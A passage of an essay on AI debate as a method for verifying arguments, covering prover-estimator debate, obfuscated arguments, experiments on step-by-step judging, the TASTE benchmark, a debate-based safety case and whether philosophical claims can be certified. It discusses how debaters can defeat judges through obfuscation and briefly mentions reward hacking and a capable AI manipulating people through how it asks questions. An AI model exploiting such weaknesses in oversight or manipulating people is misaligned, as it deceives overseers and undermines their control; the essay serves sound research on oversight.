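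Philosophers have used a similar tactic for centuries. The monk Gaunilo challenged Anselm's argument for God without having to identify the bad step. He gave an argument of the same form for a perfect island, which must also exist if the reasoning is good. Anselm replied that his reasoning applied only to the greatest conceivable being, so they disagreed about whether the two arguments were really alike.

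### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

In the physics debates, the honest debater had to pick a claim to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob says how probable he thinks the answer is.
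2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the second and third steps for it until they reach something a person can judge.

Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim they support. Alice gains the difference between this and the probability he gave it earlier if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. At the end, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new figures. Later rounds count for more, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is probably true.

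Obfuscation stops helping Alice once Bob can assign probabilities to her subclaims. Suppose she presents 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to pick one to attack, he would miss the false one 99 times out of 100. Now he can give each a probability of 99% and add that he expects exactly one to be false. Suppose Alice chooses a subclaim and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 if it's false. Over 100 such debates, she would expect to gain 0.01 in 99 of them and lose 0.99 in the other, for a net gain of zero.

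Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always do about this well using not much more computation than Alice, if each round has only a few subclaims. Their proof starts from even odds and adjusts Bob's probabilities whenever Alice could spot a pattern in his mistakes, until she no longer can. These adjustments require knowing the right answers, so nobody could carry them out in practice. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find it.

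But Bob can also treat a correct argument this way. If all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can still assign each a probability of 99% and reject the conclusion. Alice is right this time, but she can gain only 0.01 by pointing to any one subclaim. The protocol is therefore sound for all arguments but complete only for stable ones, where small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

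Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If Bob's doubt about each subclaim is at most 1%, his doubt about the conclusion is at most ρ%. Suppose that 66 of 99 studies favour a drug and the conclusion is that most of them do. Then ρ is about 4, because Bob would have to doubt each favourable study by about 25% to overturn the majority. If the conclusion needed all 66 to be right, ρ would be 66. The number of debates needed for useful training grows quickly with ρ. For a chain of 1,024 steps that Alice halves ten times, ρ is 2 in each round, and the number of debates grows like 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is no better than checking every step.

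Besides stability, the protocol requires that Alice know whether each of her subclaims is true, and that Bob have roughly the same knowledge and abilities as Alice. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the debaters are similar, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. Philosophers who have spent years on an argument may well know its weak points better than their critics do.

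The June 2025 version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but wrote in the comments on the 2025 post that it doesn't solve her original examples. It was always possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to tell good long arguments from bad ones. She conceded that her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that independence could provide stability, but they don't know whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell that they are independent.

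The only test so far with trained AI models went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had language models debate questions about long passages. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero, and her subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the protocol rewards and what training teaches. They may be right, but their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and no one planted a hidden flaw for Bob to deal with. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how hard the protocol is to train than about obfuscation. Other forms of debate have been easier to train, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports some success on mathematics tasks.

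### When every step seems fine and the conclusion doesn't

The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which uses the Quantity principle 98 times, is a good philosophical test case. Many people find it reasonable at each step to accept a larger population with slightly worse lives, but they find the conclusion absurd.

Suppose Bob is one of them. If he had to name the bad step, he would probably lose. If he only has to give probabilities, he can say that exactly one of the 98 steps is wrong and that each is about 99% likely to be right. That seems a fair description of what many people think. But he could say the same about any argument with 98 uncertain steps, even if the conclusion were true. To deny the conclusion of a valid argument with only three premises, though, he has to give at least one of them a probability of two thirds or less, and then Alice can ask him what is wrong with it.

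Alice can also shorten her argument, because all 98 steps apply the same principle. If she asks Bob how probable that principle is, he has to say that it is almost certainly false, though he can't say where it fails. His answer may be reasonable. In the puzzle of the heap, someone removes grains of sand one at a time from a heap of 10,000, and no single removal seems to turn the heap into something that isn't one. Timothy Williamson holds that one removal does, and that nobody can know which. If he is right, one step of the argument is false and even an ideal critic couldn't locate it. Other philosophers deny that there is a sharp line, so they would also reject Bob's claim that exactly one step is wrong.

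The long version of Alice's argument isn't stable, because it needs all 98 steps. The short version is stable, since small doubts about its few premises add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. But Bob's doubt about the Quantity principle is large, so the debate depends on whether a judge accepts that principle. If the judge doesn't, Alice needs other support for the Repugnant Conclusion, such as the fact that rival theories also have repugnant implications. But much of this support, like much of the case against her, relies on people's reactions to enormous populations. If those reactions are unreliable, a lot of evidence on both sides could fail at once.

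A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post thought this problem was typical of the things people argue about most, because "wrong beliefs come in sets". The commenter's example was the objection that God can't explain the complexity of life, since God would be even more complex. A Christian who follows Plato can answer that God is perfectly simple, and defend that answer with other parts of the same philosophy. Someone who accepts such a system may see many separate reasons for a belief, when to an outsider they all seem to rest on the same assumption. Another commenter pointed out that the Christian could say the same about the critic.

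Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that arguments can be divided by type, with a proof assistant checking the parts in which every step must be correct and debate handling the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. This would also help in philosophy. If a computer has verified that the Repugnant Conclusion follows from a few principles, no one needs to worry about an error in the 57th step, and a judge can consider the principles one by one.

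An argument with many parts is more likely to survive a mistake in one of them when some of the evidence comes from outside philosophy. The case that fish feel pain, for instance, draws on their nerves, their behaviour after injury and their response to painkillers, and a mistake about one of these needn't affect the others. But all of this evidence supports the conclusion only if nerves and behaviour of this kind are signs of feeling, which is a philosophical claim.

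## Experiments in judging arguments piece by piece

Dividing an argument into parts helps a verifier only if people can judge the parts. A comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* distinguishes two versions of this assumption. In the strong version, people can break any question into easier ones themselves and combine the answers. In the weak version, someone else may break the question down, and people only have to recognise whether each part is right, given the parts it depends on. Certificates need only the weak version, because the prover writes them.

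### Film reviews, one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested something close to the weak version in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or that it was false. They then argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false, using a few subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second person who knew the review chose quotations that seemed to undermine each step.

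The judges had not read the review, and each one saw a single step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw the quotations for one subclaim and estimated how likely it was to be true. An argument passed only if every step passed. For comparison, Ought showed people the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, or the main claim alone.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
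|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Accuracy of 69% is modest, since someone who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time. The step-by-step check was nearly sound but far from complete. It also isn't clear that the subclaims helped, because the difference between 65% and 69% is small and the people who judged a main claim from its subclaims could see up to 600 characters of text, compared with 400 for those who saw only quotations.

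Even these figures are generous, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data. The best rule for full arguments rejected a step if the most sceptical judge, or nearly the most sceptical, gave it less than a 23% chance of being correct. With about 32 judgements per argument, one sceptical judge could cause a true claim to be rejected. When Ought used the median judge and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

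A rule like this rejects a larger share of true claims as arguments get longer. The full arguments had about four steps on average, and 10 of the 24 true claims passed, which implies a pass rate of roughly 81% per step. If steps passed independently at that rate, a true claim with a 20-step argument would pass less than 2% of the time.

The choice of rule mattered so much because people disagreed widely about the same step. They were also too trusting on average, and usually rated even false claims as more than 50% likely to be true. Ought concluded that judging arguments step by step can expose some bad ones, but that the method was brittle even with so few steps.

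Some of the mistakes look like small cases of holism. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but he was describing immature adults, one of whom had finished college. The clues were scattered through the review, and rebuttals had to be quotations of no more than 200 characters. A one-sentence rebuttal in the opponent's own words could easily have explained the problem, so this failure is stronger evidence against Ought's rules than against judging by steps. Ought suggested allowing such rebuttals in future.

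The rules are harder to blame when judges overlooked a gap in the evidence. Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics caused the excitement. The reviewer was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. With a middling pass mark, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that some key evidence was missing.

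True claims could fail for the opposite reason. One review described a woman's run of bad luck, including a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The whole paragraph conveys that the film is good, but no single sentence conveys much of that. Ought expected larger arguments to handle such cases better, but did not test any.

### Judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

Anyone in Ought's experiment could have settled most of the claims by reading the review, but philosophers who disagree about free will have no such text. Two people can read all of Gettier's paper and still disagree about whether its argument succeeds. An experiment therefore resembles philosophy only if the judge would lack the skill to weigh the evidence even with full access to it.

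Most of the well-known debate experiments tested whether debate helps judges who lack information the debaters have. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges could not read, apart from passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate, again about stories hidden from the judges. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

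Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge more directly, using weak models to judge debates between stronger ones. When the judge could not see the text, it clearly did better with a debate than when answering unaided. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed. This is a discouraging sign for philosophy, though weak models may be poor stand-ins for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report such a difference in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If it holds generally, experiments with weak model judges will underestimate how much debate can help people.

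Other recent experiments differ in whether the judges lacked information or skill. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19, and found that two AI advisers arguing opposite sides helped more than one. Those judges probably lacked facts, but some also had strong opinions that interfered with their judgment. The 2026 trial of prover-estimator debate with small models used long passages, so it mainly tested access to information. The physics debates at OpenAI came closer to testing skill, since the judges could read the whole question but knew less physics than the debaters.

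People differ in how well they judge arguments, even when they all read the same text. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which psychologists and students judged whether arguments were plausible. The psychologists were right about 80% of the time and the students about 70%. The gap was larger for weak arguments, of which the psychologists caught nearly 80% and the students 60%. The psychologists also took longer, so patience may explain some of the difference.

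Nobody has yet reported a human trial of prover-estimator debate. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes one, along with experiments on whether small changes in what people see lead to large changes in the outcome. The wide disagreement among Ought's judges suggests this could easily happen.

### One objection at a time

A judge can also assess an argument by the objections to it, without anyone dividing it into steps. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a game that does this. In its example, someone asks what to do with a $100 note they found, and an AI system suggests buying a kitten. A second system objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The judge decides whether this objection would succeed if nobody answered it, and then the first system may answer that a friend would take the kitten. A debater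 gains one point for an objection that convinces the judge and loses two if the opponent then defeats it. The game assumes that every bad objection has a good answer that the judge can recognise.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about whether people can judge arguments piece by piece. It contains short texts defending positions in ethics, decision theory and other subjects, along with 951 critiques of them. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 for several qualities, including how central its target was and how successfully it attacked that target. They had both texts in front of them, so the scoring depended on their skill.

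One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, the second is that all her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique an overall score of 0.05 or less, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts scored this one between 0.95 and 1.

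Smaller pieces aren't always easier to agree on, however. In another example, four experts rated the objection that voters still have to think strategically under approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Scores for the objection's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. The experts who thought the objection stronger didn't always think it more central, and the differences partly cancelled out. Cooper and colleagues advise multiplying strength by centrality rather than using either score alone, because raters can divide the credit between the two differently.

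Judges also need context to weigh an objection. The objection that utilitarianism breaks down when there is an infinite amount of happiness matters much less if the theory's defender has limited it to finite cases. The experts could see such limits because they had the whole position text, while most of Ought's judges saw only a few lines.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. Experts agreed with one another much more than with models. Their ratings were not perfectly consistent, and the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100 at matching them. One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, and the experts settled on a detailed scoring guide and discussed many of their disagreements. Philosophers from other traditions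 might agree with them less.

The same index includes a test that needs no expert opinion. One copy of a model estimates the probability of a claim, and a separate copy estimates the probability that this claim and another are both true. If the second estimate is higher, at least one of the two must be wrong. The test doesn't show which, just as the impossibility theorems about populations don't show which assumption to reject.

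### TASTE and judgements of whole proposals

Experts agree much less when they have to weigh everything at once. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers to judge proposals for AI safety experiments written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Nobody had carried out the research, so there were no results to show who was right.

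Before the discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs, but these are the clearest cases, so the estimate doesn't show how reliably researchers judge proposals in general.

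The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to 50%. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so we can learn little from the ranking of models.

TASTE tests judgements of whole proposals, so these results don't show whether anyone can judge an argument by its steps. But comparing them with scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index suggests that the kind of judgement matters. Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91, but it scored near chance on TASTE. On the index, models mostly judge single objections, with the position in view. The two tests also differ in subject and scoring, so this comparison is only suggestive.

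Recordings of the discussions help explain why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which rereading could fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could eventually settle those. Another 21% came from weighting or combining importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More careful reading would not resolve these disagreements, which are much like the problem Lewis described of deciding whether a theory's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

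A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A low score on TASTE could therefore reflect noisy labels as well as poor judgement.

### A test with planted errors

None of these studies tests whether people can find a known error hidden in a philosophical argument. Cooper and colleagues' dataset comes closest, because some of its critiques are mistaken, but the only basis for saying which ones is the experts' opinion. Researchers have marked errors for such tests in subjects with uncontroversial answers, like programming. A similar test in philosophy would show whether the difficulty is in following arguments.

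Researchers could begin with arguments that philosophers already take seriously. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes rewriting arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as explicit premises and conclusions. Experts kept about two thirds, so 90 candidates would yield about 60 usable arguments at that rate. Researchers could use a proof assistant to confirm that each conclusion follows, then make a flawed copy of each argument and use a tool like Nitpick to confirm that its conclusion no longer follows.

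Half the errors should be contained in a single step. An example is inferring from "every action aims at some good" that there is one good at which every action aims, a mistake that some readers find at the start of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The other half should be spread across several steps. For instance, an argument about the ten-person society could use "respect" in step 2 to mean counting everyone's satisfaction equally, and in step 9 to mean never sacrificing one person for others. Each step would look fine to someone who couldn't see the other. If judging step by step catches the single-step errors but misses the shifts in meaning, holists would have experimental support for one of their claims.

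Each participant would see only one version of an argument, in one of three conditions:

- **Whole:** one person has 30 minutes to read a ten-step argument and decide whether the conclusion follows.
- **Steps:** ten people have three minutes each to judge one step, given the steps it relies on.
- **Debate:** one debater says that there is an error and the other denies it, and a judge has 30 minutes to read the exchange and decide.

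The researchers would tell the critic where the error is in half the debates about flawed arguments, and only that there is one in the other half. If critics won far more often when they knew the location, the difference in win rates would measure how much debate suffers when nobody can find the mistake.

The researchers would have to count good arguments rejected as well as bad ones accepted. If people wrongly object to 5% of good steps, and one objection is enough to reject an argument, a ten-step argument with no errors will be rejected 40% of the time. The researchers would also need about 150 independent verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% accuracy, and more if several verdicts concerned the same argument. Each verdict in the steps condition takes ten people.

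People are also more forgiving of arguments for conclusions they already believe. The researchers could ask participants for their opinions beforehand and include arguments on both sides of each question. Testing both students and professional philosophers would show whether training helps, as it seemed to for the psychologists.

This design works only for errors of reasoning, because researchers could plant a false moral premise only if they already knew which moral premises are false.

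## What a certificate would certify if philosophical truth is in doubt

Soundness means that false claims fail the check, so nobody can tell whether a checker is sound without some standard of what is false. We have one for errors of reasoning, because a tool like Nitpick can confirm that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. No such tool exists for a claim like "It is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments". Some philosophers think this claim is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. Others think its truth depends on what people would value after enough reflection, and still others think it isn't the kind of claim that can be true.

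A certificate for the claim about pigs could therefore attest to at least four different things:

| What the certificate attests | The certificate is wrong if | What might serve as one |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: using pigs is wrong, whatever anyone thinks | Using pigs isn't wrong | Nobody knows |
| Derivation: the claim follows from stated premises | It doesn't follow | A machine-checked proof |
| Reflection: people would accept the claim after a long, ideal process of reflection | They would reject it | A debate that predicts the result |
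| Reliability: the claim comes from a reasoner who is usually right | The reasoner is often wrong | A record of earlier answers |

Only derivation has a standard of error that nearly everyone accepts, and a derivation doesn't show that its premises are true. How the others are related depends on what moral truth is. If "wrong" just means whatever people would condemn after ideal reflection, then certifying what they would condemn also certifies what is wrong. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this would make the truth easier for an AI system to find, since one could verify what people would care about in other circumstances. But one can't verify whether moral facts are of this kind, as Bentham's Bulldog notes in the same essay. If moral truth is independent of people, they could reflect flawlessly from bad starting points and still be wrong. If there is no moral truth, reflection may be the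 best standard available.

### A procedure too expensive to run

Debate researchers already use a standard that resembles ideal reflection. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and part of this one is meant to show that debate training makes the system's answers correct. People often can't check those answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a procedure called M, which would take far too many resources to run but which they assume would give correct answers.

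M produces every possible argument and counterargument at every stage and has a simulated human judge rule on each complete path. With ten possible statements per turn and six turns, there would be a million paths, but a real debate follows only one. Good debaters look ahead and choose their best statements, so the winner is probably the side that would have won if judges had considered every path. The UK AI Security Institute compares a debate to a game of Go, which is evidence of who the better player is even though it is only one of many possible games.

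The safety case then needs to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true and would still be if M were slightly different. Theorems about debate can help to show the first claim, but no theorem establishes the second, and UK AISI lists several ways it could fail. People may know some things only from long experience with examples, and be unable to argue for them step by step. M could also accept a falsehood if an argument used a word in two senses, because judges who see only the ends of the paths might not notice. The judges could also share a bias, and Irving has pointed out that this can make M's answers wrong whether or not training reproduces them.

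UK AISI limits its safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements. Excluding them may be hard, because one of the system's jobs is to help researchers decide which projects to pursue first. The TASTE test showed that researchers sometimes disagree about such choices because they weigh a proposal's merits differently.

### What M would be for philosophy

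For the question about pigs, M could go through every line of argument anyone might make about animals and ask people to judge each one. Irving writes the procedure as M(H), where H stands for human judgement, and the answer can change depending on who the judges are. If they were people from 1700, a debate that perfectly reproduced M's answer would also reproduce their mistakes about animals.

M would also need a rule about what each judge has already heard. In Dai's 2019 account of philosophy, the arguments people have considered affect how they evaluate the next one. If a new judge rules on each path, that judge has heard only six statements and knows nothing about the other 999,999 paths, which falls well short of ideal reflection. A single judge who works through all the paths will learn along the way, but then the order of the paths may affect the rulings.

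The order in which someone hears two arguments about pigs may affect what they conclude. One argument is that suffering is equally bad whatever species suffers, and the other is that medical experiments on animals have saved many human lives. Someone who hears the argument about suffering first may accept it, and later think of the lives saved as something people gained by doing wrong. Someone who hears about the lives first may become confident that the experiments are right, and treat them as a counterexample to the principle about suffering. Reflective equilibrium permits both responses. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of arguments, from two orders for two arguments to more than 3.6 million for ten.

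In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of cases like the trolley problem affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The study used a short questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether the effect would survive years of reflection. But Forethought's *Project ideas* warns that people who adopt poor views may lose the judgement they would need to correct them, especially in subjects like ethics that have few objective standards.

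If order matters, M needs some way to combine many verdicts into one. Suppose the debaters control the order, judges tend to keep whichever view they hear first, and Alice always speaks first. She would win a debate arguing that using pigs is wrong, and she would also win a separate debate arguing that it isn't. M would then give definite but contradictory verdicts. Researchers could detect this by holding both debates, even without knowing the right answer.

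M could instead measure the share of orders that lead people to condemn the experiments. A random sample of 1,000 orders would estimate that share to within about three percentage points. A share of 60% might be weak evidence of a moral fact, or it might only describe people. A stricter M would accept a claim only if every order led people to it. Bob could then refute a claim by giving one order that leads people to reject it, so refutations would again be short. Passing this test would be impressive, but the claim about pigs probably wouldn't pass.

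Dependence on order doesn't show that there is no right answer. In the scoring model of the trolley problem, people who started from different places could get stuck on different views even though one view was best.

### Carlsmith on reflection that could have gone differently

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, considers the possibility that some philosophical questions have no best view. He sees philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, as people did when they asked whether Gettier's Smith has knowledge. For example, he isn't sure there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to pigs. He thinks even people who share a set of values could refine it differently and reach different verdicts. They might still care about refining it in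 a particular way because that way was in some sense their own, even if they couldn't say exactly what it was.

Carlsmith leaves open whether ethics is like this. If it is, teaching an AI system to do ethics would resemble bringing someone up in a culture more than teaching them mathematics. He suspects the same is true of some questions outside ethics, such as whether an old concept still applies after science has changed how people understand the world.

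A certificate about reflection would then have to specify whose reflection. One group might have a certificate that the experiments are wrong while another had one that they are permissible, and both could be correct. In the first comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai objected that much of human philosophy has to be wrong, given how much people disagree. He saw only two ways to choose a standard, and neither seemed acceptable to him. People could impose their own tradition on everyone else, or AI systems could somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions or a compromise between them. Elsewhere Dai has written that solving such problems seems to require finding the right way to reflect, with a case for it so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing. Nobody has anything close to that, and even reflective equilibrium is disputed. Another commenter warned Carlsmith against building it into the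 definition of human-like philosophy.

Carlsmith thinks that in many cases little depends on the answer. For example, someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. His main example of a case where the answer matters a lot is manipulation. A very capable AI system might be able to predict that a person will answer a question differently depending on how the system asks it. The person's answer then can't settle which way of asking would be manipulative. An M that relies on people's verdicts has the same problem, because someone has to decide how to ask the questions.

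### The 2025 exchange about ground truth

In May 2025 Dai raised these worries in a comment on UK AISI's post about its safety case. He expected debates to present human judges, real or simulated, with kinds of questions they had never considered. People handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for AI systems to learn. Irving replied that he broadly agreed. One remedy he suggested was to turn part of a subject into a formal theory so that fewer steps need human judgement, though he thought this might be difficult for philosophy.

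Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that a formal theory of this kind is right. He gave decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction as examples of proposals that looked good at first but turned out to be flawed. The next reply, almost certainly also by Irving, compared both with Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works over a wide range. Dai objected that philosophers can't say exactly where their theories work. He added that people are prone to accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. The split between analytic and continental philosophy seemed to him an example. He still hoped that people, if left to themselves, could make progress over time in some way he didn't understand.

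The last reply on the physics comparison, again apparently Irving's, was that debaters may not need the better theory. They may only have to recognise that a question falls outside the range where people have tested the old theory, and decline to answer it. Declining would be a serious handicap if, for example, competing AI systems were using the better theory, but he thought there was a chance of avoiding that situation.

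Physicists can measure where Newton's theory starts to fail. At a tenth of the speed of light, it gives a moving object's energy correctly to within 1%. They also had warning of its limits, since astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit the theory, more than 50 years before Einstein explained why. Philosophers have warnings too, such as the Repugnant Conclusion. But they can't measure how far from ordinary cases they can trust a moral theory, which makes it harder for a debater to show that a question is outside the theory's range.

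Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher who had given UK AISI comments on its work, disagreed with Dai more sharply. He distinguished questions whose true answers take a lot of computation to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only weigh their intuitions against one another and work out what they want. He accepted that the first kind is a problem for debate, but expected the problem to appear sooner in technical subjects and hoped for solutions that work in any subject. He thought ethics and decision theory clearly belong to the second kind. He shared the worry that people could waste most of the future's value by deliberating about them in the wrong way, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work.

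A well-known puzzle in decision theory shows what he had in mind. A very accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expected you to pay $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Now that the coin has landed, paying loses $100. A verifier can check both calculations, but on Soto's view, deciding which to act on means choosing which probabilities to reason from, which is a kind of moral deliberation. Dai finds decision theory far more confusing than the comparison with physics suggests.

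Soto's distinction matters for certificates because if a question has no true answer, a check on the answer can't be sound or unsound in the ordinary sense. A certificate could only certify something else, such as what follows from some premises or what certain people would endorse. But sorting questions into his two groups is itself philosophy. Someone who thinks cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it will say that ethics has true answers, and neither they nor their opponents have a test the other side would accept. The people in a debate may also be unable to tell the difference, since they would see only an unfinished discussion whether the answer takes a very long time to find or doesn't exist. Dai's worry about judges doesn't depend on the distinction, because a technical debate could also confront them with something they have never considered.

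### Trusting reasoners with a good record

People trust a calculator without checking every sum, and they might trust a philosopher or an AI system in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI. People would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving different weight to intuitions, or to simplicity compared with fitting the data. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust the best system's answers to philosophical questions.

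If a system gets 980 out of 1,000 checkable questions right, it will probably get about 98% of similar questions right. But philosophical questions may not be similar. Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection that good reasoning in checkable subjects may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics a reasoner may also need to start with the right intuitions.

Suppose a system that strongly favours simple theories gets 92% of the checkable questions in science and forecasting right, while one that gives more weight to judgements about particular cases gets 88%. Simplicity helps in science partly because a complicated theory can easily fit errors in the data. On the trolley problem, the higher-scoring system might keep the principle of saving as many lives as possible and discard the judgement that pushing a man in front of the trolley is wrong. Its score is little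 evidence that this judgement is an error like those in the data. A utilitarian could reply that moral intuitions are also full of errors, but that is another philosophical claim that the tests didn't check.

Current AI systems also give some reason for caution. They have solved famous problems in mathematics but did poorly when measured against the noisy expert judgements in TASTE.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that Shulman's proposal might fail but thinks it gets about as close to the right answers as people can hope for. The essay also suggests that training could give AI systems better intuitions than people have, for example by removing the human tendency to neglect a problem's scale. A reader commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter replied that people don't have to rely only on a system's record, because they can also think about how the two kinds of subject might differ and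 adjust for any difference.

One reply, apparently from the author, suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. The essay's examples of philosophical knowledge include that the external world is real and that average utilitarianism isn't the right moral view. A list like this would partly make up for the lack of agreed false claims to test a checker on. The reader still wanted to ask whether a system's basic principles were plausible in themselves, and pointed out that someone has to decide which philosophical answers to label as right.

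Under another plan in the essay, philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, even if they disagree with the systems' views. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if reasoners can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and another reader asked why anyone should believe that. Bentham's Bulldog also worries that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well. Both could then have excellent records and still produce certificates for opposite conclusions. The essay suggests trusting AI systems on questions where differently trained ones agree. But if they all learned from the same human writing, they might agree only because they picked up the same intuitions.

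## Whether assurance without understanding is enough in philosophy

An AI system with an excellent record might output the claim that experiments on pigs are wrong, without reasons that anyone could follow. Even if people had good grounds for believing the claim, many philosophers would feel they still lacked most of what they wanted. Mathematicians have faced a similar problem since 1976, because they are sure of some results that nobody can fully explain.

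### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain an arrangement of regions from a certain list, and that any map with one of those arrangements leads to a smaller map that also needs five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest. Alfred Kempe had tried this method in 1879 with only four cases, and nobody found his mistake for 11 years. Appel and Haken had more than a thousand cases and needed a computer to check them.

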